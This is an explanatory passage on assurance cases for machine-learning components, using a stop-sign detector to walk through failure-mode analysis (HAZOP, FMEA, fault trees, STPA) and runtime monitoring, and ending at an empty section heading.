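# Linking the failure modes of data-driven predictions to fallbacks in assurance cases

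## What is an assurance case, and why must it cover failed predictions?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will do what its makers claim in a stated use. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and developers now write them for driverless cars and other systems that act on a machine-learning model's predictions. Some of those predictions will be wrong, so the case for such a system must set out how they can fail, what the system or a person does in response to each kind of failure, and why that response keeps the risk acceptable.

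*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988. The reasoning was that a regulator can set the goals, but the people who build and run a system know best how to meet them and should have to argue that they have. Driverless cars are the latest addition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety agency, lists a valid safety case among what manufacturers would have to submit under the draft UN rules. A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, and according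 to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), it keeps the safety-case approach.

Safety cases have critics, and even supporters such as Habli and colleagues concede that they can become paperwork that does little for safety. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan raised this danger. Habli and colleagues also concede that robust evidence for safety cases as a way of regulating is lacking. Industries have adopted them largely because the idea looks sound.

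### The parts of a case

An assurance case is a "reasoned, auditable artefact" that supports a top-level claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) takes this definition from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops at every stop sign". Evidence is something a reviewer can check, such as a test report or a log of road trials. A strategy is the reasoning step that breaks a large claim into smaller ones. Context is the conditions under which the claim holds. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not support.

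Many engineers draw these parts in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, maintains the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A claim (a "goal" in GSN) is a rectangle, a strategy is a parallelogram, and a piece of evidence (a "solution") is a circle. Context is a box with rounded ends, and an assumption is an oval marked with an A. Arrows with solid heads point from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads point to context and assumptions. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prefer claims–arguments–evidence, a scheme with much the same content.

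A camera component that tells a car whether there is a stop sign ahead makes a good example. Kläs and colleagues use one, and so do Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, where they present AMLAS, a six-stage method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. The top of such a case could consist of five nodes:

- G1, a rectangle: "The stop-sign component is acceptably safe in this car."
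- C1, a rounded box beside G1: "Public streets in Germany."
- S1, a parallelogram under G1: "Argue over each failure mode of the component."
- A1, an oval beside S1: "The list of failure modes is complete."
- G2, a rectangle under S1: "The car handles missed stop signs acceptably."

G2 would have sibling goals for the other ways the component can be wrong. At the start of a project, each of them has a small hollow diamond, the GSN symbol for an argument not yet developed. Once the tests are done, a circle that refers to the results replaces the diamond.

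The arrows down from G1 represent the strong claim that if G2 and its siblings are all true, G1 is true as well. This claim depends mostly on A1. If the team overlooked a failure mode, every rectangle under S1 can be true and G1 still false. Drawing the argument does not prevent this, and SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish an argument's truth. The drawing does let a reviewer see where to challenge the argument.

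C1 describes the component's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which engineers intend it to work. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines the term almost identically for automated driving. Cars can leave their ODD, and Kläs and colleagues give the examples of a car crossing the border into France and of Germany changing the design of its stop signs. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the top claim of its template into two branches, one for operation inside the defined context and one for operation outside it. A component would need the outside branch even if it never made an error on German streets.

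### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

A data-driven component is a part of a system whose output comes from a model learned from data. For the stop-sign component, developers collect labelled photographs instead of writing rules about red octagons, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels well enough. The photographs take the place of a detailed specification, as Paterson and colleagues put it, so engineers lack what they would normally check the software against. For example, the photographs don't settle whether a sign half-hidden by a branch counts as a stop sign.

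*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) argues that a complete specification, giving the correct output for every input, is impossible in all but the most trivial applications. A single high-definition video frame, for example, contains more than six million colour values. Even a requirement that sounds plain, such as "detect a pedestrian in the road", leaves open how far away the pedestrian may be, how much of them may be hidden, and how many misses in a row would lead the car to do something dangerous.

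Software does not wear out. Given the same input in the same state, it produces the same output, right or wrong, so engineers usually try to find and remove design faults. Kläs and colleagues point out that a trained model is just as repeatable, but much more likely to keep some faults after this effort. They want engineers to estimate how often the remaining faults will take effect, as well as trying to remove them.

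It is also hard to tell from a trained network's inner workings why it produced a given output. Burton counts this among the obstacles to assurance, since it hampers the search for causes and the design of checks on the output. Standard software checks, such as those for division by zero, still apply to the program that runs the model. But that program can run without error, with a working camera and processor, while the model gives the wrong answer.

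Lee and colleagues go further and argue that most premises of the classical safety case, including precise specifications and known failure modes, do not hold for AI. Their main concern is generative AI, where new abilities appear after training and a supplier may change the model without the owner's control. A stop-sign detector that its maker trains once and then freezes is an easier case. Its failure modes can at least be listed, although not all the conditions that trigger them are known in advance.

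### One missed sign, from fault to harm

Engineers distinguish between several things that people call "failure" in everyday speech. Suppose a car approaches a junction in a German town late in the afternoon, with the sun low behind the stop sign.

The fault is in the model, which never learned to recognise signs against glare because its training photographs included few of them. Burton calls such a weakness an insufficiency and the glare a triggering condition. The fault was present on every earlier drive but had no effect until the glare triggered it.

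The wrong prediction is the component's output at that moment, "no stop sign".

The failure mode is the kind of error to which this output belongs, here a missed sign. It is a category, and signs missed in fog or behind a parked lorry fall into it too. Paterson and colleagues describe several others: a tree or an advertising board taken for a stop sign, a real sign placed in the wrong location, a stop sign taken for a give-way sign. A correct detection can also come too late for the car to brake. (Engineers have systematic methods for drawing up such lists.)

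The hazard is a state of the whole car, in which it is heading for the junction at speed and nothing on board is about to brake. A wrong prediction does not always lead to this hazard, because a stored map may show the stop line or a second sensor may detect the sign.

Harm is the collision and the injuries. If the junction happens to be empty there is no harm, though the hazard was real.

Which wrong predictions are dangerous depends on the system around the component. Kläs and colleagues consider a safety function whose only job is to make the car stop at stop signs. They count a safety violation only when the component misses a sign and gives no warning that its answer may be wrong, since the car can act on a warning. They do not count detections of signs that are not there. Paterson and colleagues, who consider the car in traffic, do treat these as a safety problem, because a car that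 brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. Their reading is safer for a whole vehicle, and it means that a fallback that brakes whenever the prediction is in doubt also carries risk.

### The link between failure and response

After a wrong prediction, the car usually still has some time to respond correctly before the hazard occurs. The link is the part of the assurance case that covers this time, a documented chain with five parts. For the missed sign, the chain might run as follows.

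| Part | Missed stop sign in glare |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The component outputs "no stop sign" although there is one within 80 metres |
| Detection | A runtime monitor, a mechanism that watches the component during the drive, flags the images as too poor to trust |
| Response | The car sets the component's answer aside and slows down as if a stop sign might be there (its fallback) |
| Resulting safe state | The car reaches the junction slowly enough to stop at the line |
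| Evidence | Results from glare images and from track tests of the whole sequence |

If the assurance case doesn't name the failure mode, the monitor has no definite target. A team can install a detector of unusual images, but nobody can tell whether it flags missed signs. Burton therefore wants the effectiveness of such measures argued separately for each class of error. Without detection, the car never uses its fallback of slowing down, even if that fallback is sound.

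A monitor is of little use unless the system can respond to what it detects. Paterson and colleagues require that when monitoring finds the component short of its safety requirements, the wider system has some means of recovery, such as an alternative component or a different mode of operation. The response must also aim for a safe state, or it may replace one hazard with another. Whether it is safe for a car to stop, for instance, depends on where it stops. In their example of a misplaced sign, a car on a motorway detects a sign meant for vehicles on the exit, stops abruptly on the main carriageway, and may cause an accident.

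Evidence matters because the other parts can each look fine on paper but together take too long. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 80 metres in a little under six seconds. If it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 32 metres to stop. That leaves 48 metres, or about three and a half seconds, for the monitor to raise its flag and the car to act on it. A monitor that takes four seconds to produce a result would be useless at this junction, even if it performed extremely well on stored images.

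Some failure modes are hard to link to a fallback. Burton notes that errors of omission can be harder to detect afterwards than false alarms, and that some classes of error may have no effective countermeasure during operation. Another program can check a falsely detected sign because it appears in the output, but a missed sign leaves nothing to check, so catching it may require a different sensor, such as radar. Where an error cannot be detected, developers have to state this in the assurance case and support the case with better training data, a narrower ODD or a lower speed.

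### Why high accuracy is not enough

Even a component with 99% accuracy needs an assurance case that covers failed predictions. If one image in a hundred shows a stop sign, a component that always outputs "no stop sign" is 99% accurate but misses every sign. Kläs and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the miss rate only on images that contain a stop sign.

Safety also depends on how the misses are distributed. Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. In a test with 100 signs and 40 frames of each, a detector may therefore miss 200 of the 4,000 frames. Suppose one detector misses two frames at every sign. The car can still detect each sign in the other 38 frames, and it stops at all 100. A second detector misses all 40 frames at five signs and gets every other frame right, so the car drives through five junctions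 without stopping. If the tester pools the frames, both detectors score exactly 95%. Glare and overhanging branches tend to produce the second pattern because they persist from one frame to the next. Burton argues more generally that later processing can filter out scattered errors, but consecutive errors are harder to detect, so a requirement may need a separate limit on them.

A score that combines several kinds of error can hide an increase in one of them. For the trained model, Paterson and colleagues translate their requirements into a single figure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines missed signs, false signs and position errors. A model can improve on that figure while missing more signs if it improves enough on the other two. Paterson and colleagues therefore ask for a separate demonstration that the threshold satisfies each of the original requirements. Any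 such score also depends on the test images. Burton observes that nobody can fully describe how often each condition occurs on real roads, so a measured failure rate only approximates the rate in use.

Better accuracy reduces how often the fallback is needed, but it does not eliminate misses. Kläs and colleagues use, as an illustration, a target of less than 0.002 for the probability of missing a sign without a warning. If each sign counts as one trial, a car that encounters ten stop signs a day and only just meets the target will miss one without warning about every fifty days, and the accuracy figure does not determine whether the car still stops when that happens.

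## How are the failure modes of a predictive component found and catalogued?

The safety case for the stop-sign component addresses a list of failure modes one by one. Engineers draw up such lists using four main methods, which differ in where the analysis starts. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) or a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they start with the component and work out what would follow if its output were wrong. In a fault tree analysis, they start with the hazard and trace it back to combinations of events that could cause it. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start with commands, such as the command to brake, and work out when each would be unsafe.

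### HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP in the 1970s to find out what could go wrong in a plant. A team of specialists divides the system into parts and lists the relevant properties of each part, such as the flow through a valve. The team combines each property with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "late" to identify possible deviations. For example, "more" and "flow" give "too much flow". For every plausible deviation, the team writes down causes, hazards and mitigations. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) describe these steps in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* and adapt them to machine learning.

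Guidewords written for equipment such as valves do not transfer directly to perception components such as cameras. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points out that the HAZOP standard has no guidewords for the tasks of an automated vehicle. In the SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues reinterpret five existing guidewords for perception. For example, "more" means the component detects more objects than are present. They also suggest two new guidewords, "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible".

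The table applies all seven to the stop-sign component. "Late" and "value" come from SHARD, a HAZOP variant for computer systems. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses SHARD.

| Guideword | Failure mode of the stop-sign component | Possible effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Less | Missed sign: no detection although a stop sign is there | Drives through the junction |
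| More | False sign: a tree or advertising board counts as a stop sign | Brakes for no reason |
| As well as | Extra scope: a sign for the side road counts for the main road too | Stops on the main road |
| Part of | Partial sign: the component finds only the half not hidden by a branch and overestimates the distance | Brakes late |
| Other than | Wrong class: a stop sign counts as a give-way sign | Slows down but does not stop |
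| Late | Late detection: the output comes too close to the junction | Stops beyond the line |
| Value | Wrong position: the sign is real but the reported location is not | Stops in the wrong place |
| Intermittent | Flickering detection: the sign appears in some frames and vanishes in others | Begins to brake, then releases |
| Erroneous but credible | Believable error: a false sign at a junction where a stop sign would be normal | Brakes, and a plausibility check finds nothing odd |

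SHARD also has the guideword "early", but detecting a stop sign early only gives the car more time to brake. The team would exclude this deviation because only deviations that could lead to a hazardous outcome are kept.

"Erroneous but credible" overlaps with the other rows. A missed stop sign is usually credible, because most stretches of road have no stop sign. A stop sign detected in the middle of a motorway is not credible, and a simple check could reject it.

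The table is short because the component has only one function. A system with ten parts, five properties per part and nine guidewords would give the team 450 deviations to discuss. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of this combinatorial explosion and notes that success depends greatly on the analysts' ability. Qi and colleagues add that the choice of guidewords is subjective and that experts may record the same cause in different words.

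### FMEA

Hawkins and colleagues recommend a method like HAZOP while the design is still abstract, and FMEA once engineers know which parts they will use and how those parts fail. Their example is a shuttle whose cameras work poorly in intense, low-angled sunlight, so it may drive too close to the footpath. An analyst would struggle to find this failure before the engineers have chosen the cameras.

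An FMEA is a worksheet with one row per failure mode. For the missed sign, the columns might read:

- Function: report every stop sign within 80 metres.
- Failure mode: missed sign.
- Effect: the car enters the junction without stopping (severity 9).
- Cause: few training photographs with the sun behind the sign (occurrence 4).
- Control: a monitor that checks image quality (detection 6, where 10 is the hardest to detect).
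- Risk priority number: 9 × 4 × 6 = 216.

*Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applies FMEA to a text-to-image system, multiplies the three scores in this way to decide which failure modes to tackle first. The product can mislead because failures of very different severity can get the same number. A false sign that scores 5 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 3 for detection gets 90, and so does a very rare failure that would kill someone and that hardly any monitor would catch (10 × 1 × 9).

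Tying the scores to frequencies helps. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) does this for machine learning in a clinic. Its occurrence scale runs from below 0.01% to above 5%, and its detection scale rates the chance that a failure goes unnoticed, from less than 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 5.

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) carry out an FMEA on misread traffic signs. Reading a 20 limit as 70 is a serious failure in their analysis, while confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing is fairly benign, since both signs warn drivers to watch out. They multiply only probability and severity, leaving out detection because the system works in real time. That suits their purpose of deciding how much weight to give each of three networks in a vote. A safety case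 that relies on fallbacks needs the detection column, because it shows which monitor would trigger the fallback.

### Fault trees

A fault tree for the car could have "car enters the junction without stopping" at the top. An AND gate below it joins two events, the component reporting no sign and the stored map showing no stop line. An OR gate below the first event joins its possible causes, such as glare, a tree branch in front of the sign or a wrong class. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of events that can cause the top event, such as glare together with an outdated map. If a cut set contains a single event, the car has no fallback for that event.

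Fault trees traditionally model parts that break, but a trained network can miss a sign even when every part is intact. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller therefore adds a new kind of event, the "deficiency", which combines a weakness of the model with the condition that exposes it. He tried this on a small rover that brakes for pedestrians, with "collision" and "unintended stop" as the hazards. The cut sets showed where mitigations were missing, but he did not yet have a method for assigning probabilities to deficiencies.

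Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, proposes one. Since a trained network is repeatable, the element of chance lies in which inputs occur. Pai therefore defines the probability of failure as the sum of the probabilities of all inputs that the model gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of input x, and 1(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 otherwise. For public roads this gives only an estimate because, as Burton notes, nobody fully knows P(x).

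Pai's own example is an aircraft system that detects "No Entry" signs at an airport and alerts the pilots. The system is allowed to lose the alert without the pilots noticing at most once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier fault tree for the system allowed 4 missed-sign failures in 10,000 flights, and Pai halves this to 2, partly because an aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight. The component looks at 12 consecutive images and confirms a sign once it has detected the sign in a set number of them, whether or not those images are consecutive. Missing the sign in one image is therefore harmless, so the failure mode in the tree should be "sign not confirmed".

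### STPA

STPA, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as a problem of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, and then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to what. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For "brake for the stop sign" they are:

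- Not provided: there is a stop sign ahead, but no brake command.
- Provided when it causes a hazard: the car brakes on a clear road with another car close behind.
- Wrong timing or order: the command comes too late for the car to stop at the line.
- Wrong duration: the command ends before the car has stopped.

The analysts look for causes only afterwards. The first unsafe command could result from a missed sign, or from braking software that does not act on a correct detection. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) reports a road test in which a BMW correctly identified fixed stop signs but did not act on them. An FMEA of the sign recogniser alone would find no failure here, but there is still a hazard if the driver expects the car to stop.

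Stefanakos and colleagues used two of the methods on a robot that supports patients with reduced upper-body strength during a mammogram. They applied SHARD to technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to the interaction with users. Many of the hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misreading the system's state, rather than from broken components. Because each method covered a different part of the problem, the study does not show which finds more hazards. *Beyond the ML Model* applies both FMEA and STPA to a single system, and cautions that results can differ drastically with the scope chosen for the analysis.

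### Accurate outputs that are hazardous

All the rows in the HAZOP table describe wrong outputs. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, argue that this leaves something out. They classify hazardous outputs by two questions. Was the output expected, meaning in line with what the developers saw when they validated the model? And was it accurate, meaning close enough to the true or optimal value? This gives four hazard contribution modes, which they illustrate as follows:

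- Expected and accurate: a lane-keeping system measures its distance to a lane marking correctly, but road workers have removed that marking and it no longer applies.
- Expected with error: small sensor errors add up, so that the lane boundary seems farther away than it is.
- Unexpected and accurate: a drone learns that banking left is a good way to avoid a collision, and does so in a head-on encounter where the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right.
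- Unexpected with error: a detector that did well in validation misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background.

In the first example, traces of the old marking remain visible on the road. The training data included no removed markings, so the model never learned to disregard them. It finds the old line and measures the distance to it accurately, and the car steers by that line into the neighbouring lane. An accurate output can still be unsafe because accuracy is judged by comparing the output with a reference value, whereas safety depends on the state of the whole car.

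The stop-sign component could do something similar if a lorry ahead were carrying a stop sign to a building site. The prediction "stop sign, 20 metres" would be correct, but the car might brake hard in flowing traffic. A monitor that estimates whether the prediction is correct would not be designed to catch this. The car would need another kind of check, such as whether the sign is moving or whether the map shows a junction.

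Unlike failure modes, some of which are harmless, hazard contribution modes are all hazardous by definition. Smith and colleagues want engineers to use hazard contribution modes alongside FMEA. They think better data and training can largely prevent the two expected modes, but that handling the two unexpected ones will depend more on detection and recovery during operation.

### Catalogues of causes

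The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise even though nothing has broken. Its two central terms are "functional insufficiency" and "triggering condition". For the missed sign, the functional insufficiency was the model's weakness and the triggering condition was the glare.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives an example with parked cars, where the functional insufficiency is that the automated car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. This results from a specification insufficiency, since nobody specified that the environment contains hidden areas where pedestrians may be. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. One remedy that follows directly is to use training data in which hidden areas are labelled.

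The BMW from the road test also failed to identify a stop sign that a school crossing guard was holding. The reason is not public, but a similar analysis might be that the specification covered only signs on posts, the model never learned hand-held ones, and the guard with the sign was the triggering condition.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how teams turn such conditions into tests. They start from the operational design domain, identify conditions that could affect performance, and build a scenario with pass criteria for each. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI agents to generate the scenarios, and counts a scenario as a triggering condition if a safety measure *g* falls below zero at any moment of the simulation. For the stop sign, *g* could be the distance to the line minus the braking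 distance. A car 30 metres from the line that needs 32 metres to stop has a *g* of −2.

A component may meet its performance target on average but miss it under one particular condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) tests for this in a laser-based detector of other cars and distinguishes three outcomes: the evidence shows that the detector meets the target under the condition, the evidence shows that it does not, or the data are insufficient to decide. In the second case, the supplier can choose a different detection threshold for that condition, but the car then needs a signal for when the condition holds. Alternatively, the manufacturer can narrow the design domain or add a safeguard elsewhere in the car. In the third case, the team has to record more data.

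Other catalogues go back to how developers built the model. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) start from a published list of AI safety concerns, by which they mean weaknesses peculiar to AI that can make a system less safe. Examples are:

- inaccurate data labels
- problems with synthetic data
- poor model design choices
- lack of robustness
- lack of explainability
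- an inadequate specification of the design domain
- data drift, a change in the incoming data after deployment.

A team selects the concerns that apply to its system and breaks each one down until it is specific enough to test. For a driverless train's track detector, "inaccurate labels" might mean that one person marks only the metal rails in the training images and another marks the whole track. "Lack of robustness" becomes a list of conditions that includes sensor noise, poor light, droplets on the lens and partly hidden track. A table then links the concerns to measures.

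Qi and colleagues arrive at similar entries by applying HAZOP to the development process itself. For the step "labelling", the guideword "wrong" describes incorrect labels, which lead to low prediction accuracy. They call this a latent hazard because a wrong label cannot hurt anyone until a deployed system acts on what the model learned from it.

### Which entries a fallback can attach to

Data drift, missed signs and failures to brake are successive stages of one causal chain, and each allows a different response. A catalogue that mixes them in one column is therefore of little use for planning fallbacks.

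| Stage | Example | How it can come to light | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Data drift: towns gradually put up signs of a new design | Statistics over weeks of driving | Retrain the model or narrow the design domain |
| Triggering condition | Low sun behind the sign | Poor image quality at that moment | Slow down |
| Failure mode | Missed sign | A map or second sensor disagrees | Slow down and prepare to stop |
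| Effect | No braking close to the line | Speed and remaining distance | Brake hard, if there is still room |

Data drift can cause missed signs, false signs and wrong classes. It cannot be detected from a single image, so a car approaching a junction cannot respond to the drift itself, although its maker can. A fallback during the drive must rely on something the car can detect in time, usually the triggering condition or the failure mode.

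A failure mode's effect is easier to define than the failure mode itself. *Argus* (2025), a safety framework for self-driving software, counts a stop-signal violation when the car's speed stays above a near-zero threshold while it overlaps the signal's zone, and a stall when the car almost stops outside any such zone. Argus applies the violation rule to the car's predicted path, so it can warn before the violation happens. But at 50 kilometres an hour, a warning less than 32 metres from the line comes too late for the car to stop with gentle braking.

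If the car cannot detect a failure mode, engineers can still try to bound how often it happens, using evidence from tests, or limit the damage it does, for instance by capping the car's speed near junctions.

### Language models as analysts

These analyses are laborious. An STPA considers four ways each command can be unsafe, so a system with 20 commands needs 80 entries. Several groups have therefore given the work to large language models.

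Some results are encouraging. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, tested their free tool on analyses built by engineers and researchers, and report high accuracy. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also finds language models effective at working through a checklist of unsafe commands. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, describes work by Xu in which ChatGPT listed failure modes for products such as electric scooters and car seats, including some that human analysts had missed. Human experts remained in charge of checking and ranking them.

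The largest test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had less favourable results. It gave nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, cases from a collection of 3,000 that certified engineers had analysed in industrial projects. All the cases concern a car that produces drive force when it should not. The models had to describe the hazard and the people at risk, then rate the hazard's severity, how often the situation occurs and how well people could still avoid harm. A fixed table turns these ratings into a safety level.

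The models almost always correctly named the people at risk, but their best score for the causal chain leading to the hazardous event was 0.200 out of 1. They tended to leave out details such as a downhill slope, a slippery surface or the distance to the car in front. The best score for the safety level was 0.261 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. A program with a few fixed rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

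Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share of cases they wrongly rated as needing no special safety level, a dangerous error, from 14.9% to 41.0%. Wu and colleagues studied only one drivetrain malfunction, and later models may do better. Still, the details the models omitted are the kind that an ISO 21448 analysis records as triggering conditions, so a list of failure modes for a camera could have the same weakness.

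Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, try to prevent omissions with ordinary software. For every command and each of the four types, their program opens a slot in which the model must either describe an unsafe command or explain why none applies. With models from five vendors, the tool listed 45 to 183 unsafe commands per system. Omissions are still possible because the model itself lists the controllers and their commands in free text, and the program opens no slots for a command missing from that list. Tetteh and colleagues also warn that tools of this kind cite nonexistent safety standards and write constraints too vague to test.

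### Arguing that the list is complete

The five-node safety case for the stop-sign component included an assumption that the list of failure modes was complete. Hawkins and colleagues instead treat completeness as a claim that needs evidence. The team must show that it has identified the potentially hazardous failures completely and correctly. The evidence is a report that describes the analyses and justifies the choice of methods.

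Part of this claim can come close to proof. Suppose the component outputs a class, a position and a time for each sign. The output can then be wrong only if it misses a sign, includes an extra one, or gives the wrong class, position or time. These five categories cover every wrong output by definition, but they are very broad. "Missed sign" includes signs missed because of glare, fog or graffiti, as well as a missed crossing guard's sign, and a monitor that catches one of these cases may not catch the others.

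To split the category, the team needs a list of triggering conditions. These are conditions in the world, and there is no logical point at which the list is finished. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they can hardly show that their list for the track detector is complete, so they also call for a separate search for unknown weaknesses. Accurate but hazardous outputs fall outside the five categories because the outputs themselves are not wrong. Smith and colleagues do not claim that their modes are complete either, and offer them as a guide to systematic thinking.

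A team can look for failure modes using methods with different starting points, and then test how often errors occur that are not on its list. Suppose the car passes 3,000 stop signs, chosen at random from the roads where it will operate, and every error fits an entry on the list. The team can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 signs will produce an unlisted error, as long as the roads stay the same. For a car that meets ten stop signs a day, that still allows about one such error every hundred days. The list therefore needs a final entry for unknown kinds of error, with a response that works without knowing the cause, such as a lower speed at every junction.

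## How can a system tell that a prediction is failing?

During testing, engineers can compare every prediction with the correct answer. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that correct answers are often unavailable once a system is in use. A runtime monitor therefore has to rely on indirect signs that a prediction is wrong.

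*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check for signs of failure. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the operating conditions are those the designers intended. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the model's internal values or its output for signs that this particular model is wrong.

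A system may need to check its location, its input and the model itself, as traffic signs illustrate. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) imagine a car built for Europe that encounters a Chinese sign. The sign is outside the car's operational design domain (ODD), and a simple location check would reveal this. A rare European sign is inside the ODD but appears in only a few training images, so a comparison with the training data might flag it. A third sign may appear in many training images, yet the model failed to learn it because its developers tuned it for the best overall score. Both the location and the image are then ordinary, so only a check on the model itself could reveal the problem.

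### Checking the operating conditions

An ODD monitor is usually a list of rules. Dario and colleagues wrote one for a system that finds the runway in camera images while an aircraft is landing. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and at most 4 degrees to either side. Roll, pitch and yaw have similar limits. For each image, the monitor takes the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and compares the six numbers with their ranges. If the roll angle is 12 degrees and the limit is 10, the monitor rejects the image before the model runs.

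Engineers can verify and certify rules like these, which is hard to do with a second neural network. But the rules cover only conditions that someone has written down and a sensor can measure. The ODD for the runway system also requires clear daylight without fog. The dataset contained no weather records, so the monitor did not check the weather. A foggy image taken from the right position would therefore pass. Any image that the model gets wrong under permitted conditions would also pass.

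### Comparing the input with the training data

An image contains too many values to check each against a range. Dario and colleagues' OOD monitor reduces it to four: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, a measure of how varied the image is. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the four values for every training image.
2. Fit a curve, here a beta distribution, to each of them.
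3. Set cut-offs so that only the most extreme values, such as the outer 1%, lie beyond them.
4. During operation, compute the same four values for each new image and reject it if any of them lies beyond its cut-offs.

This reduces availability somewhat, even in normal operation. If the cut-offs remove 1% at each end of all four curves, the monitor may reject up to 8% of images that are just like the training data.

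A monitor of this kind can catch glare, noise or a badly exposed picture. It does not analyse content, so it would not flag a stop sign of a new design in good light. Detecting new content requires a method that can interpret the image. One option is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its training images and tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. Such methods can also react to novelty that does not matter. Hodge and colleagues cite the example of a robot that learned to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings. A building with black ceilings differs from its training data, but the ceiling colour is irrelevant to avoiding obstacles.

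### Looking for signs of error in the model

The term "out-of-model-scope" comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs for which its answer is correct:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here Ω(x) is the true answer for input x. Two networks trained on the same photographs usually have different scopes, so an OMS monitor is specific to one model.

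The runway system uses a box monitor. Just before its output, the detector produces a short list of numbers for each object it finds. The developers collect these lists for correct detections in the training images and sort them into groups. For each group, they record the smallest and largest value at every position in the list, which defines a box. During operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose list falls outside all the boxes. Suppose each list has only two numbers and there is one group, in which the first number lies between 2 and 4 and the second between −1 and 0. The monitor then accepts a detection with the values 3 and −0.5 and rejects one with 3 and 1.2.

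Keeping only the correct detections matters because a few wrong ones can make a box much larger. One network that Guérin and colleagues studied misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Across all their tests, leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

A box monitor checks only the objects the detector has found, so designers need a separate rule for images in which the detector finds nothing. Dario and colleagues mention a monitor by Rahman and others that uses the network's internal features to look for missed traffic signs.

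### Uncertainty as a trigger

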